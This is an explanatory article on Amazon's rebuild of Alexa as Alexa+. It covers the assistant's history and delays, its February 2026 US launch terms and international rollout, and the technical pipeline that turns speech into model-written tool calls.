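# Amazon's US launch of Alexa+ and its competition with Gemini, ChatGPT and Siri

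## Why did Amazon rebuild Alexa?

In November 2014, Amazon launched Alexa, the voice assistant on its Echo line of household speakers and screens. Amazon later rebuilt it as Alexa+ using large language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. The company announced the new version in February 2025 and opened it to everyone in the United States on 4 February 2026. Alexa+'s main competitors are Google's Gemini for Home, the voice mode of OpenAI's ChatGPT, and a rebuilt Siri that Apple released in September 2026.

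The original Alexa matched what people said to a fixed set of commands. It handled small household jobs reliably but did most other things poorly. That weakness mattered more after ChatGPT was released at the end of 2022 and millions of people got used to asking computers for things in ordinary sentences. Amazon previewed a replacement ten months after ChatGPT's release. Customers waited another eighteen months for it, largely because Amazon had to fit a new kind of software to an old product that people already relied on.

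### How the original Alexa worked

Rohit Prasad, then Alexa's head scientist, described how Alexa handles a request in Amazon's *How our scientists are making Alexa smarter*. A small program on the Echo listens for the wake word, usually "Alexa", and the device then sends what the person says next to Amazon's servers. Speech recognition software there turns the sound into text and works out when the speaker has finished. Another program converts the text into a structured interpretation of what the person wants. Alexa then selects a "skill", roughly the equivalent of a phone app, to handle the request, and a speech synthesiser reads out the reply.

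Most of Alexa's strengths and weaknesses come from the structured interpretation. Amazon's engineers explained it in *Just ASK* (Kumar, Tucker and colleagues, 2017), a paper about the skills that outside developers write. Every request has to end up as one "intent" with values for its "slots". The engineers compared the intent to a function in a computer program and the slots to its parameters. In one example, a developer defines an intent called GetHoroscope with slots for a star sign and a date, then lists sample phrases, such as "get me my horoscope". If somebody asks for tomorrow's horoscope for Leo, the software picks GetHoroscope and fills in "Leo" and tomorrow's date. The developer's server looks up the text and sends it to Alexa to read aloud. Household controls follow the same pattern. *Snips Voice Platform* (2018), a paper on another company's assistant, describes an intent called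 SwitchLightOn with "kitchen" in the slot for the room.

With "fixed commands", people could vary their wording but could ask only for things a programmer had added. Kumar and colleagues combined a rule-based recogniser, which guaranteed a match for every phrase the developer had listed, with statistical models that could often catch unlisted phrases. Alexa as a whole consisted of small machine learning models and thousands of handwritten rules, according to Goldman's *How Amazon blew Alexa's shot to dominate AI* (2024). For factual questions, it used technology from Amazon's 2012 purchase of the British start-up Evi and searched a defined stock of facts for the right one, according to *Amazon races to transplant Alexa's 'brain' with generative AI* (The Irish Times, 2025, first published by the Financial Times).

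This design suits a kitchen timer, which needs only one intent and one slot. The same words produce the same result every time, and the user knows at once whether it worked. Owners mostly used Alexa for simple tasks like this. According to leaked internal documents that Bloomberg obtained and Tech Monitor summarised, most owners used voice only to play music, set timers and turn on lights. Within three hours of switching the device on, most had also found half the features they would ever use. Amazon replied that other features were popular too, including shopping, video and home controls (Voicebot, 2021).

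Alexa failed on open questions such as "what can I cook for a friend who hates fish?", because no developer writes an intent for them and no stock of facts holds the answer. Follow-up questions failed because the software treated each request largely by itself. In an example Prasad gave MIT Technology Review, a person asks for the name of Adele's first album, then what year it came out and how many copies it sold, and then says "Play it". Earlier versions of Alexa could not identify what "it" was, though later ones sometimes could.

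Skills made conversation even harder. While a skill was open, the user could not reach Alexa's ordinary functions until it closed. Kumar and colleagues had deliberately isolated skills so that a badly made one could not harm the rest of Alexa, and they accepted that this would make conversation somewhat less natural. They did provide simple dialogues. If a user asked for a cab, Alexa could ask for the destination and then check that "Portland" meant Portland, Oregon. But nothing carried over from one skill to the next. Eric (2024), who worked as a research scientist at Alexa for two and a half years from 2019, called the result "conversational AI by an opinionated bot committee" in *How Alexa Dropped the Ball on Being the Top Conversational System*.

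### What a large language model changes

A large language model is software trained on very large amounts of text to predict which words are likely to come next. It can interpret a request in almost any wording and write a reply that nobody scripted. It also uses the whole conversation so far, so it can connect the "it" in "Play it" to something mentioned earlier.

By itself, though, a model only produces text. To switch on a lamp, it has to produce a tool call, a structured instruction to other software that names an action and supplies the details. A tool call looks much like the old intent with its slots filled in, but the old software chose from a list, while a language model composes the instruction by probability. It can therefore specify the wrong lamp or hour, just as it can invent a fact (what engineers call a "hallucination").

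Differences between homes make this difficult. Charlie French, Amazon's director of smart home, said in 2023 that the model had to handle a "seemingly endless amount of variation" in which devices customers own, what they name them and where they put them.

Another concern was latency, the delay between the end of a spoken request and the start of the reply or action. Prasad had described a constant tension between accuracy and latency in the original Alexa, and large models need more computation than small ones. Echo owners were used to lights that came on promptly. A tap on a wall panel that Amazon announced in 2023 could turn on a light in as little as 300 milliseconds.

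At Amazon's scale, even a low error rate would also produce many failures. Amazon (2023) stated in its live blog of that year's product launch that customers were using Alexa tens of millions of times an hour. At ten million requests an hour, the low end of that range, one error per thousand requests would mean 10,000 failures an hour, or 240,000 a day, many of them in tasks that the old software had handled well.

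### From the first Echo to ChatGPT

Amazon began selling the Echo on 6 November 2014, by invitation only. The price was $199, according to the launch-day report *Amazon debuts Siri-style virtual assistant in speaker* (2014). *Forget Siri, Amazon now brings you Alexa* (Lorenzetti, 2014) compared it with Siri, which Apple had introduced on the iPhone 4s in 2011. When Amazon opened sales to all customers in June 2015, the Echo could play music, give the news and weather, set timers and keep lists, and the company had recently added control of some lamps and switches. Google Assistant followed in 2016. Holloway's *Voice Assistants (Siri)* credits Alexa and Google Assistant with more features and better voice recognition than Siri had.

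Sales of Alexa devices grew quickly, from more than 20 million by 2017, according to Goldman, to around 500 million by 2024, including those made by Amazon's partners. But the range of tasks people used Alexa for did not grow as quickly. Amazon had long sold Echo devices at a loss, hoping Alexa would draw people to its other services, so customers who only set timers were a disappointment.

OpenAI released ChatGPT in late November 2022. *Leaked Amazon documents identify critical flaws in the delayed AI reboot* (Del Rey, 2024), citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that Alexa staff were testing it within hours and found that its code for controlling some Alexa features was at times better than what Amazon's own systems produced. One former project manager told Goldman the mood was "a bit panicked". A senior data scientist told Goldman that he had gathered evidence about the coming wave of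 AI in mid-2022 but failed to persuade his directors. By March 2023, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, was dismissing voice assistants of that generation, including Microsoft's own Cortana, as "dumb as a rock" (Bove, 2023, *‘They were all dumb as a rock’*).

Amazon demonstrated a new Alexa on 20 September 2023. David Limp, then head of devices, chatted with it on stage about college football, broke off several times to talk to the audience, and resumed the conversation each time without repeating the wake word. Amazon promised US customers a free preview "soon" on Echo devices they already owned, including the original 2014 model.

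### Why it took so long

The preview never reached the general public. Goldman interviewed more than a dozen former employees in 2024 to find out why, and one said the new Alexa "didn't meet the go/no-go criteria" for release. Like other language models of the time, it made things up and sometimes produced toxic content.

The first problem they describe is joining the two systems. A researcher who interned on the team said that, shortly after ChatGPT's release, nobody had yet shown that a language model could reliably switch on the lights when a person said "I can't see, turn it all on". Other former staff said models were still inconsistent at tool calls well into 2024. One manager came to believe that Amazon would have to run two complete systems side by side for a while, one for the old functions and one for conversation. His superiors wanted to abandon the old one, and were still saying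 so when Amazon laid him off in November 2023.

Amazon was also short of conversational data. Its years of recordings were mostly clipped commands, because customers had learned to talk in what one scientist called "Alexa language", so the team had to generate artificial dialogues to train on. A former research scientist told Goldman that the Alexa model had trained on 3 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), compared with 15 trillion for Llama 3, a Meta model of the same period. He also said that the team mostly had Nvidia's older A100 chips rather than the newer H100s.

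The way Amazon had organised Alexa made these problems worse. The division had 10,000 employees before its lay-offs, in large separate groups for music, shopping, the home and so on, and each wanted to adjust the shared model with its own data. When the home group trained the model to handle lights better and the music group then trained it on songs, it got worse at lights. Engineers call this "catastrophic forgetting", because later training overwrites what a model learned earlier. One scientist said finding a balance across twelve such groups was "almost a lottery". Former staff also complained that Amazon repeatedly put generative AI for its cloud customers ahead of Alexa.

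Amazon disputed much of this. Its spokesperson told Goldman that the former scientists' information was "dated", that the company had hundreds of thousands of AI chips, and that it had not made Alexa a lower priority. But Amazon could have had that many chips and still given the Alexa team too few. The spokesperson also denied that privacy concerns had kept the team from using Claude, a model from the start-up Anthropic, in which Amazon is a large investor, but she declined to give evidence of how the new Alexa used it. Whatever happened earlier, The Irish Times listed Claude among the new Alexa's models by January 2025.

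The former employees' claims about technical problems are much better supported than their claims about organisational trouble, because Amazon conceded the technical problems. Nearly all the former employees spoke anonymously, and some had lost their jobs. Eric, who used his own name and described mislabelled data and feuding managers, left in 2021, so he could not have seen the rebuilding effort, though his account does suggest that the organisational trouble began before ChatGPT. In January 2025 Prasad, by then head of Amazon's artificial general intelligence team, said that hallucinations, latency and reliability still needed work before release. "Hallucinations have to be close to zero," he said. The new Alexa also had to call on hundreds of outside services, quickly and at a cost Amazon could afford, and those services were already receiving billions of requests a week.

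More than a dozen pages of internal Amazon papers from August to November 2024, obtained by Del Rey, support this account. In them, employees called latency "a critical issue requiring significant improvements". People who tried the new version rated their satisfaction at 4.57 out of 7, below the target of 5.5. The papers mentioned at least three planned announcement dates in 2024, the last of them 14 November, and Amazon missed them all. Employees expected the new Alexa to launch with just over 300 skills, compared with about 100,000 for the old one. They also expected it not to run on older Echo devices used by some 3.8 million people, despite Amazon's 2023 promise. Amazon's spokesperson replied that some of these plans did not reflect what customers would eventually get, and that the work was not as simple as adding a new model to the old service.

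She was right, and her point probably explains more of the delay than any single failing inside Amazon. OpenAI could release a chatbot that made mistakes because nobody yet depended on it to turn off the bedroom lights. Amazon's new assistant had to handle the everyday tasks that millions of households had used Alexa for over a decade before it could offer anything better. Apple was having similar trouble with Siri.

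### The unveiling and Early Access

Panos Panay, who had succeeded Limp as head of devices, presented Alexa+ in New York on 26 February 2025. "We have been limited by technology," he said of the years before, in remarks Amazon (2025) posted live. The modernisation had been "bumpy", according to Axios' *Amazon debuts Alexa+, its next-generation AI assistant* (2025), with both Amazon and Apple struggling to merge their older assistants with generative AI.

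Panay promised a release in waves, beginning within weeks. The first wave, called Early Access, began on Monday 31 March 2025. An Amazon spokesperson said it went to a "small number" of customers, Android Authority reported, and the company limited it to owners of one of four Echo Show models, the Echo speakers with screens. Several features from the February event were missing. Internal documents described them as not yet up to Amazon's standards for public release, according to *Amazon’s AI assistant Alexa+ launches with some missing features*, a Washington Post report carried by The Spokesman-Review. Some would not arrive for another two months, and others would take longer. Amazon declined to comment.

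## What did Amazon release in February 2026, and on what terms?

On Wednesday 4 February 2026, Amazon ended Early Access to Alexa+ and opened the assistant to all its customers in the United States. Members of Prime, Amazon's subscription for free delivery, streaming video and other benefits, got it at no extra charge. Everyone else could pay $19.99 a month for the full assistant or use a limited text version for free.

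Panay had announced the $19.99 price and free access for Prime members a year earlier, at the New York event where Amazon unveiled Alexa+. The free text version was new. Amazon also stopped requiring people to join a waiting list or buy a newer Echo, as it had during Early Access, according to TechRepublic's *Amazon Expands Alexa+ AI Assistant to All US Users After Yearlong Rollout* (2026).

In its launch announcement, Amazon (2026) wrote that "tens of millions" of customers had joined Early Access. It gave no exact figure and did not say how many were still using Alexa+. The total may include people who never asked for Alexa+, because Amazon began upgrading Prime members automatically in mid-January, according to Android Authority's *Amazon users now have three ways to access Alexa Plus*.

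### The three tiers

| | With Prime | Subscription without Prime | Free chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Price** | Nothing beyond the Prime fee | $19.99 a month | Free |
| **Alexa.com and the Alexa app** | Unlimited | Unlimited | Text only, with a limit on use |
| **Echo speakers and displays** | Unlimited | Unlimited | Not available |

Amazon limits free chat but did not publish the number. It recommended the free version for quick answers, planning and research, and reserved the "full set of capabilities" for Prime members and subscribers, but it did not list what the free version lacked. In the same announcement, it promised every user help with shopping, restaurant reservations and family calendars. The clear differences are that the free version has a usage limit and does not work by voice or on an Echo. Some functions cost extra on every tier. For example, Alexa+ can warn people about unusual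 activity on cameras from Ring, an Amazon company, but only with a separate subscription.

Few people had a financial reason to subscribe to Alexa+ by itself. Twelve months cost $239.88, about $100 more than the $139 TechRepublic quoted for a year of Prime, which included Alexa+. GeekWire concluded that Amazon had set the price mainly to show Prime members what their free benefit was worth.

Amazon offers the full version to "the whole household", but sharing it takes some setup because Alexa+ does not support switching between accounts. Adults at one address can share Prime benefits, including Alexa+, through Amazon Family once they turn on "wallet sharing". Amazon recommends that each of them accept the upgrade from their own account. Alternatively, a family can register all its devices to a single account. That means factory-resetting each shared device and setting it up again, so Amazon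 advises keeping the account that already has the most devices and routines.

### Echo owners without Prime, and older devices

Most households with an Echo and no Prime membership saw no change on 4 February, and their Echo went on running the original Alexa at no charge. To get Alexa+ on it, they had to join Prime or pay $19.99 a month, as Thurrott's *Alexa+ is Now Generally Available in the US* explained. Amazon's help page *Activate and Set Up Alexa+* confirms that there is no free version of Alexa+ on Echo devices. These households could still type questions to Alexa+ on a phone. People without Prime who had used Alexa+ during Early Access were worse off, because Amazon began to charge for it.

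Amazon has promised to keep the original Alexa going, but not for how long. Its FAQ told customers who preferred the old assistant that "it will remain available on your devices", according to Tom's Guide's *Alexa+ devices*, which added that Amazon had not said when, or even whether, it would discontinue it. The question matters most to people whose devices cannot run anything else. Amazon's *Compatibility of Alexa+ with Alexa Built-in Devices* lists these as incompatible:

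- the first two generations of the Echo speaker and of the Echo Show
- the first-generation Echo Dot and Echo Spot
- the Amazon Tap, a portable speaker
- Fire TVs that run version 5 of Amazon's Fire OS software
- the Fire 7 tablet, and any tablet on Fire OS 5, 6 or 7

T3's *Will your Echo device work with Alexa+?* also names the first-generation Echo Plus, which is missing from Amazon's list.

The list of incompatible devices includes the original Echo, despite Amazon's promise in 2023. These devices keep the original Alexa even when the owner's account has Alexa+, so paying does not help. A family with an old Echo Dot and a recent Echo Show therefore has two different assistants that both answer to "Alexa".

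As of May 2026, Alexa+ was also limited to English, according to Amazon's *Alexa and Alexa Device FAQs* for US customers.

### Upgrading and switching back

A Prime member with a compatible Echo can activate Alexa+ by saying "Alexa, upgrade to Alexa+" or logging in at Alexa.com. Subscribers to the $19.99 plan, which Amazon's help pages call Alexa+ Standard, get the new assistant automatically, as do people who join Prime through Alexa. Anyone who joins Prime another way has to activate Alexa+ separately. The assistant then introduces itself, learns the user's name and interests, offers to recognise their voice, and helps them invite others in the household to create profiles.

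Amazon emailed the Prime members it upgraded in January to say that it would update the devices registered to their accounts and that they did not need to do anything, according to Thurrott's *Amazon Starts Pushing Alexa+ to Prime Members with Echo Devices*. The email added that they could return to the original Alexa by saying "Alexa, exit Alexa+". Some had a practical reason to switch back, because Amazon acknowledged that Alexa+ could not yet do everything the old assistant did.

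Users could still switch back from Alexa+ after the launch. Amazon's *Cancel Your Alexa+ Subscription* gives two ways to cancel, by saying "End Alexa+" or online. Prime members who deactivate Alexa+ on the website lose it immediately, while paying subscribers keep it until the end of the billing period. One member of a household can leave without affecting the main account holder's subscription. Users cannot deactivate the free chat on Alexa.com and in the app.

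When someone joins Alexa+, Amazon turns on Follow-Up Mode, which lets people make further requests without repeating the wake word. If a device returns to the original Alexa, the setting stays on until the owner says "turn off Follow-Up Mode" or turns it off manually.

### Amazon's reasons

Daniel Rausch, Amazon's vice-president for Alexa and Echo, told GeekWire on launch day that the Prime offer was for people who use AI tools but cannot or do not want to pay for a subscription. He gave the example of students and others who "bounce around between different chat assistants" as they reach the limit on each free version. He called unlimited use "a really big deal for Prime customers".

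That argument does not explain the free chat, which also has a usage limit and so leaves students with the same problem. TechRepublic suggested that Amazon wanted to let people sample Alexa+ so that heavier users would join Prime or subscribe.

Amazon said it had used Early Access to gather feedback, improve performance and add safeguards, TechRepublic reported. In explaining the timing, GeekWire put more weight on competition. By February 2026, many people already used ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini habitually, and Google was planning to replace Google Assistant with Gemini across Android devices. Prime gave Amazon a quick way to reach a large audience. GeekWire cited an estimate from Consumer Intelligence Research Partners, a market research firm, that Prime had more than 200 million individual members in the United States.

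Both explanations are plausible, but neither explains why the launch came in February. Tens of millions of people already had Alexa+ by then, and the automatic upgrades had been under way for about three weeks. For many Prime members, the launch formally ended the preview of a service they were already using.

Amazon emphasised jobs around the home, as it had before the launch, rather than presenting Alexa+ as a better chatbot than ChatGPT. In *Amazon's new Alexa aims to detangle household chaos* (December 2025), Gerut gave the examples of who fed the dog and the name of a restaurant everyone had wanted to try. Rausch told GeekWire that 76% of what customers did with Alexa+ was unavailable in any other AI. He mentioned smart home controls, family calendars, music discovery and restaurant bookings, along with the thousands of devices and services Amazon had connected to Alexa over a decade.

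The 76% figure comes from Amazon's internal data, and GeekWire's article does not explain how the company decided what other assistants could not do. Smart home control, for example, is also a basic function of Google's speakers. The claim makes more sense as a comparison with chatbots that people use mainly on a phone or computer.

While preparing the article, GeekWire's reporter tried to upload an interview transcript, earlier coverage and Amazon's announcement to Alexa.com. The site accepted only one document at a time, whereas other chatbots take several. Once he had uploaded them all, though, he could ask about them aloud through his Echo devices, as he had already been doing with emails from his child's school.

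### Later changes and releases abroad

The main terms were still in force in the autumn. On 1 September 2026, Amazon revised its launch announcement "to better describe the Alexa+ tier details". The revised page lists the same three tiers and $19.99 price that Android Authority reported on launch day, so Amazon appears to have changed only the wording. In October, *Amazon Prime comes with an Alexa upgrade you should know about* (Hively, 2026) still listed Alexa+ as free for all Prime members.

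The one substantial change came in August, when Amazon gave Alexa+ to US owners of compatible Fire TV devices whether or not they had Prime. Fire TV is Amazon's line of streaming sticks and television software. The offer covered current Fire TV Sticks, the Fire TV Cube, Amazon's Ember televisions and some sets from makers such as Hisense and Panasonic. Amazon upgraded eligible devices automatically, and owners didn't need to activate a subscription.

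The free television version can do more than the free chat, because people can speak to it and use it to control other devices. They can ask for "historical dramas with strong female leads" and then for something newer, or tell it to lock the front door if they have a smart lock, according to Engadget's *Amazon's Alexa+ AI assistant is now free* (2026). It lacks Routines, which run a set of actions automatically, and other home automation features, according to Android Authority's *Amazon is giving Fire TV owners Alexa Plus for free* (2026). Amazon still limited Alexa+ on Echo devices to Prime members and subscribers, according to TechRepublic's *Amazon Makes Alexa+ Free on Fire TV* (2026), so a household without Prime or a subscription could have Alexa+ on its television but only the original Alexa on its Echo.

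Outside the United States, Amazon has mostly offered Alexa+ on the same terms, with a free preview followed by free access for Prime members. Canada's preview began in autumn 2025, and the full release followed on 11 June 2026 in English and French, at C$27.99 a month plus tax without Prime, according to Quintet's *Amazon Just Opened Alexa+ to All Canadians. Here's What's Changed* (2026). In the UK, Alexa.com went live in July, Wilmot reported in *Alexa.com is officially live in the UK* (2026). British customers were still in free Early Access in September, and Amazon's UK version of *Activate and Set Up Alexa+* said the company would not charge them automatically when it ended. By August, Alexa+ had also reached Mexico, Brazil, Germany, Austria, France, Italy and Spain, Engadget reported, and Amazon planned to add ten more regions in 2027. Early Access opened in India on 16 September, according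 to GadgetBond's *Amazon launches Alexa+ in India* (2026), and in Japan on 29 October. It is free in Japan for now, but Amazon plans to charge customers without Prime 3,000 yen a month after the preview, according to ケータイ Watch's *アマゾン「Alexa+」、提供開始 月額3000円でプライム会員は無料* (2026).

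## How does Alexa+ turn speech into an answer or an action?

Alexa+ still listens for a wake word and replies in a synthetic voice, but Amazon replaced most of the steps in between. Alexa+ uses language models to interpret the request, choose software that can carry it out, and write the instruction for that software, where the earlier Alexa matched each request to an intent written in advance. People can now ask for far more, but the assistant is slower and less predictable, and Amazon's engineers spent much of their effort on those two problems.

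Luu Tran, an engineer who worked on Alexa+, explained its design in December 2025 at re:Invent, the annual conference of Amazon's cloud business, AWS. The machine-made transcript of the talk that Kazuya published in *AWS re:Invent 2025* may contain small errors. Amazon's engineering posts and developer documentation cover other steps.

### One request, step by step

Suppose someone says, "Alexa, dim the kitchen lights and book a table for four on Friday." This example is hypothetical, but Amazon has described the general steps that follow.

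The Echo hears the wake word and sends the rest of the speech to Amazon's servers, as it did with the original Alexa. According to Tran, the wake word alone prompts the servers to look up the device, its time zone and the customer's account before the person says anything else. The time zone would help determine which date "Friday" means in a request. Tran said the software starts selecting tools for reminders when it hears "let me know when", before the sentence ends. "Dim the kitchen" would similarly lead it to select tools for the lights.

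Longer conversations are harder for a device to pick up. In Automated's podcast *Daniel Rausch on How Alexa Was Rebuilt for the AI Era* (2026), Rausch said that people who are cooking keep talking as they turn away to look at the pan. The microphones therefore have to focus more tightly on the person talking and remove more background noise. The Echo Dot that Amazon (2026) released on 28 October does some of this on the device, using a chip with a built-in AI accelerator.

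A routing system then assigns the request to a model. In an engineering post from February 2025, Amazon named two families of models, its own Nova and Anthropic's Claude. It gets both through Bedrock, an AWS service that offers models from many companies. Rausch told Automated that by June 2026, Alexa+ contained more than 70 trained models and that Amazon's own models handled most of the traffic.

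Amazon had made a similar claim in early 2025, in reply to a report that Claude powered the most advanced features. A spokesperson said Nova had handled over 70% of conversations in the previous four weeks, including complex requests, according to NBC Miami. But few customers had Alexa+ at the time, and a share of all conversations does not show which model handled the hardest ones. Anthropic's *Claude and Alexa+* confirms Claude helps power the assistant but does not give its share of conversations.

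The model also needs facts about the household. For a request about lights, the software gives it a list of the home's lights. If someone asks for music, that list only makes mistakes more likely, Tran said, so the engineers had to work out which facts to provide for each kind of request.

Some of those facts come from memory. According to Amazon's engineering post, Alexa+ recalls things people ask it to remember, such as a food they dislike. It also finds patterns in what they do and sometimes asks them to confirm a preference. Conversations carry over between devices. Rausch described his daughter studying chemical symbols on Alexa.com and asking the kitchen Echo the next morning which ones she had got wrong. According to Amazon's *Alexa+ MCP Client and App Lifecycle (Category MCP Add-ons)*, before Alexa+ uses some partners' tools, it searches the customer's earlier conversations for tools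 they have used and details such as times. It then puts what it finds into a short prompt. If this family had recently asked about an Italian restaurant, the prompt might include its name.

Next, the model selects an "expert". SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that Panay defined experts as "groups of systems, capabilities, APIs and instructions that accomplish specific types of tasks". An API is a fixed way for one program to send requests to another. The model then chooses one of the expert's APIs and fills in the details that API requires.

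It isn't always obvious which expert should handle a request. Tran gave the example of a request to let him know if Daisy, a dog, had not been fed by noon. The expert for notifications, reminders or calendars could handle it. He thought choosing the expert was probably the most difficult and important decision, because the system can rarely recover from choosing the wrong one.

The kitchen request needs two experts, one for the home and one for restaurants. Amazon built Alexa+ so that a model can make several API calls in a row, for example to reserve a table for lunch and then text the plan to a friend. It can also make unrelated calls at the same time, so the lights need not wait for the restaurant. The two calls might use these details:

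| Illustrative example | Dimming the lights | Booking the table |
|---|---|---|
| **Action** | Set the brightness | Make a reservation |
| **From the person's words** | Kitchen, lower | Four people, Friday |
| **From context** | Which lamps are in the kitchen | The date, and perhaps a favourite restaurant |
| **Still missing** | How far to dim them | The time, and the restaurant if context has not supplied it |

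When details are missing, Alexa+ first looks for them in the context it already has, then asks the customer. It could reasonably dim the lights by a standard amount, but it should not guess the time of a dinner.

Once it has the details, the model writes the tool call. In an example from Amazon's documentation, the model calls a tool named "search_hotels" with a destination (Seattle), two dates in April 2026 and the number of adults (two). The hotel company's server returns "success" with a count of zero and an empty list, which means the search worked but found no hotels. Alexa+ has to read both parts of the result, or it might tell the customer that the request succeeded. The same problem would arise if a restaurant had no free tables on Friday.

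The documentation doesn't describe a second check, such as looking up the booking in the restaurant's system. A spoken confirmation may therefore be only as reliable as the result the partner sends back. Tran says Amazon uses separate safeguards to check a model's inputs and outputs for safety.

Finally, the model writes a reply and a speech synthesiser reads it aloud. Customers can choose a personality style, such as Brief or Sassy, which changes the tone but not what Alexa+ can do, according to Amazon. If Alexa+ cannot do what someone wants, it should at least be able to discuss the problem. Rausch said "no dead ends" was one of the team's early rules. On compatible Echo Show devices, the customer can interrupt the reply without saying the wake word, according to Amazon's *Conversations with Alexa+*.

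### Does Alexa+ use a speech-to-speech model?

The original Alexa turned speech into text before interpreting it. That step loses much of what a voice conveys, such as whether a speaker who says "fine" is pleased or furious. A speech-to-speech model takes in and produces sound, so it can use tone and pace as well as words.

Amazon has such a model, Nova Sonic, which it released to outside developers in April 2025. Outside tests measured its delay at 1.09 seconds, compared with 1.18 for OpenAI's GPT-4o and 1.41 for Google's Gemini Flash 2.0, according to VentureBeat. At that time, Alexa+ used only Nova Sonic's encoder, which converts speech into a form a model can process, and its synthesiser. That December, Amazon released a successor for developers that reasons better and uses tools more accurately, according to AWS's *Announcing Amazon Nova 2 Sonic for real-time conversational AI* (2025).

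It is unclear whether Alexa+ has since adopted a complete speech-to-speech model. Rausch told Automated in 2026 that Alexa interprets the timbre, cadence and intonation of a customer's voice. As an example, he said it had sounded excited when it told him that the Red Sox, his baseball team, had won. But Alexa already had the information that he was a fan, so it could have produced that tone without analyzing his voice. Even if Alexa does interpret tone, it might not need a complete speech-to-speech model to do so, because the encoder alone might pick up a good deal of it.

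### Getting the same result every time

A language model generates its output by probability, so Alexa+ may handle the same sentence differently on different days. This variety is welcome in conversation. Tran explained that if someone says "I'm bored", Alexa+ might offer music one time and return to an earlier chat about holidays another. But a command such as "Turn on the lights" has to work every time.

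In the same talk, Sai Rupanagudi, who leads the product team for Alexa AI, gave an example of how a model can go wrong. If someone says a room looks dark, the model might reason at length about what they mean and then try to switch on a lamp that the home does not have. Listing the household's real devices in the prompt makes this less likely. Engineers call this general technique "grounding", and Amazon also uses it to base answers about the news on current reports from publishers.

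Each choice also adds another chance of error. Suppose Alexa+ has to choose the expert, the API, the kinds of detail to supply and the values of those details. If it gets each one right 99% of the time and the errors are independent, the whole call will be right about 96% of the time. At 95% for each choice, the figure falls to 81%. These rates are only illustrative, but they show why a model that seems accurate at each step can still be too unreliable for a task like switching on a light.

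The team's first remedy was to put examples in the prompt, each pairing something a customer might say with the correct API call. This helped at first, but as the engineers found more bugs and added more examples, accuracy fell because the models followed the examples too closely or lost track of other instructions. Tran compared it to squeezing a balloon, where fixing one problem caused another elsewhere. Former employees had described a similar problem with training.

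The team eventually removed many of the examples and redesigned the APIs so that their names made their purpose clear. According to Tran, redundant instructions, such as telling a model to use "create reminder" to create a reminder, made it less accurate.

Experts help by shortening the list of tools that a model has to choose from. *Scalable LLM Agent Tool Access in the Cloud* (2026), a study of other AI systems, found that a model given every tool description at once picked the right tool 92.4% of the time from a set of 15 but 78.2% of the time from a set of 640. Methods that narrowed the list first did better on the larger set. But the shorter list may leave out the right tool, which is why Tran worried so much about choosing the wrong expert.

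Amazon also limits what a model can send to some partners. For restaurant bookings and several other common services, Amazon defines the interface and supplies the dialogue, according to its *Overview of the Category SDK*. The model can still select the wrong restaurant, but the format of the booking request is already set.

This tuning made Alexa+ more reliable but also "more and more robotic", Tran said, so the team gave it back some freedom in conversation.

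### Making it fast enough

Rupanagudi said that Alexa+ had to acknowledge a request within a couple of seconds at most, even when the work behind it was complicated.

*Held While Waiting* (2026), a paper on the computing that AI agents use, reports a median time of 4.23 seconds for 50 calls to Claude Haiku 4.5 through Bedrock in September 2026. At that speed, four calls in a row would take about 17 seconds, far longer than the two-second target. Alexa+ should be faster, because some of the test replies could run to 1,536 tokens and a tool call needs far fewer. But even much faster calls would soon use up the two seconds if each had to wait for the one before.

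Amazon's engineers first tried to reduce response time with familiar methods, such as running independent tasks at the same time and fetching information early. These helped, but not enough. The team then found that its models took much longer to write a token than to read one (several orders of magnitude longer, according to Tran), so the length of the output affected response time most. Having a model write out its reasoning before it answers is a common way to improve accuracy, but it produces a lot of text that customers never hear. The team used this technique to find faults during development and turned it off in the live service.

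Amazon may have been able to add more reasoning since 2025. In September 2026, it announced a new Alexa+ hub for Fire TV with better reasoning, as part of a set of upgrades due to begin in November (Rao, 2026, *Amazon is upgrading Alexa Plus with new features*). People choosing a film can probably tolerate a longer pause than people waiting for a light to turn on.

The team also used caching to avoid repeating work. Most of each prompt, including the description of the assistant and the list of available tools, is the same for every request, so the system stores the model's processing of that part and reuses it. The fixed text has to come before the changing text because the stored processing can be reused only up to the first difference. Order also affects accuracy, since models tend to give more weight to text near the end of a prompt. Prompt caching is now a standard feature, but Tran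 said it did not exist when his team needed it, so they had to develop it with AWS and the companies that supplied the models.

Another method, "minification", shortens the prompt so that it is quicker to process. For example, the software can replace a smart lamp's long identifying code, which means nothing to a language model, with a short one and restore the original afterwards. Minification also helps with caching, because the prompt for a command like "Alexa, stop" no longer contains a different code for every customer.

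Alexa+ sometimes sends a request to two models at once, a technique known as speculative execution. The software starts acting on the output of a small, fast model while a larger, slower one processes the same request. If the outputs agree, the customer has saved some time; otherwise, the system discards the first output and uses the larger model's. According to Kazuya's transcript, the early action must be harmless or easy to undo. In the kitchen example, Alexa+ could safely start looking for free tables on Friday, but it should not book one until the larger model's output confirms the request.

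Tran said that making fewer calls to the models helped most. The team combined small APIs into larger ones so that a model could do in one step what had taken several. For example, a single "dim this room" instruction might replace separate steps for finding the kitchen lamps, checking their brightness and lowering it. The engineers also further trained models from outside suppliers on the kinds of requests Alexa receives.

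Some requests, such as "Alexa, stop", do not need a language model, and Amazon keeps many smaller, specialised machine learning models for them. It combines several methods to choose which model to use, because running every model on every request and taking the best answer would use far more computing capacity.

Tran explained how Amazon made Alexa+ faster, but he gave no timings for any of these changes.

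### Partner services and websites

Alexa+ can book the table in two ways. If the restaurant uses a service connected to Alexa+, such as OpenTable, the model sends a tool call through that service's interface. Amazon's partners also include Uber for rides, Ticketmaster for events and Grubhub for food. Many smaller businesses have no suitable interface. Amazon said in its engineering post that it had taught Alexa+ to complete tasks on their websites as a person would.

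A partner's API is the safer route because its fields are always the same and it returns answers in a form that software can read. On a website, the assistant has to find the right box or button on each page, which probably takes several model calls, and a redesign could cause errors. Engadget's *Amazon's generative AI vision for Alexa is appealing, but unproven* described the website method as a way to reach businesses that lack the resources to build an API just for Alexa+.

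Customers cannot always tell which method Alexa+ is using. At the 2025 unveiling, Rausch showed it arranging an oven repair through Thumbtack, a marketplace for local tradespeople, and completing the booking "behind the scenes". Amazon presented this as an example of the assistant's new agentic abilities, meaning that it carries out tasks for the customer. But Amazon's engineering post listed Thumbtack among the services that the Alexa+ architecture connects to.

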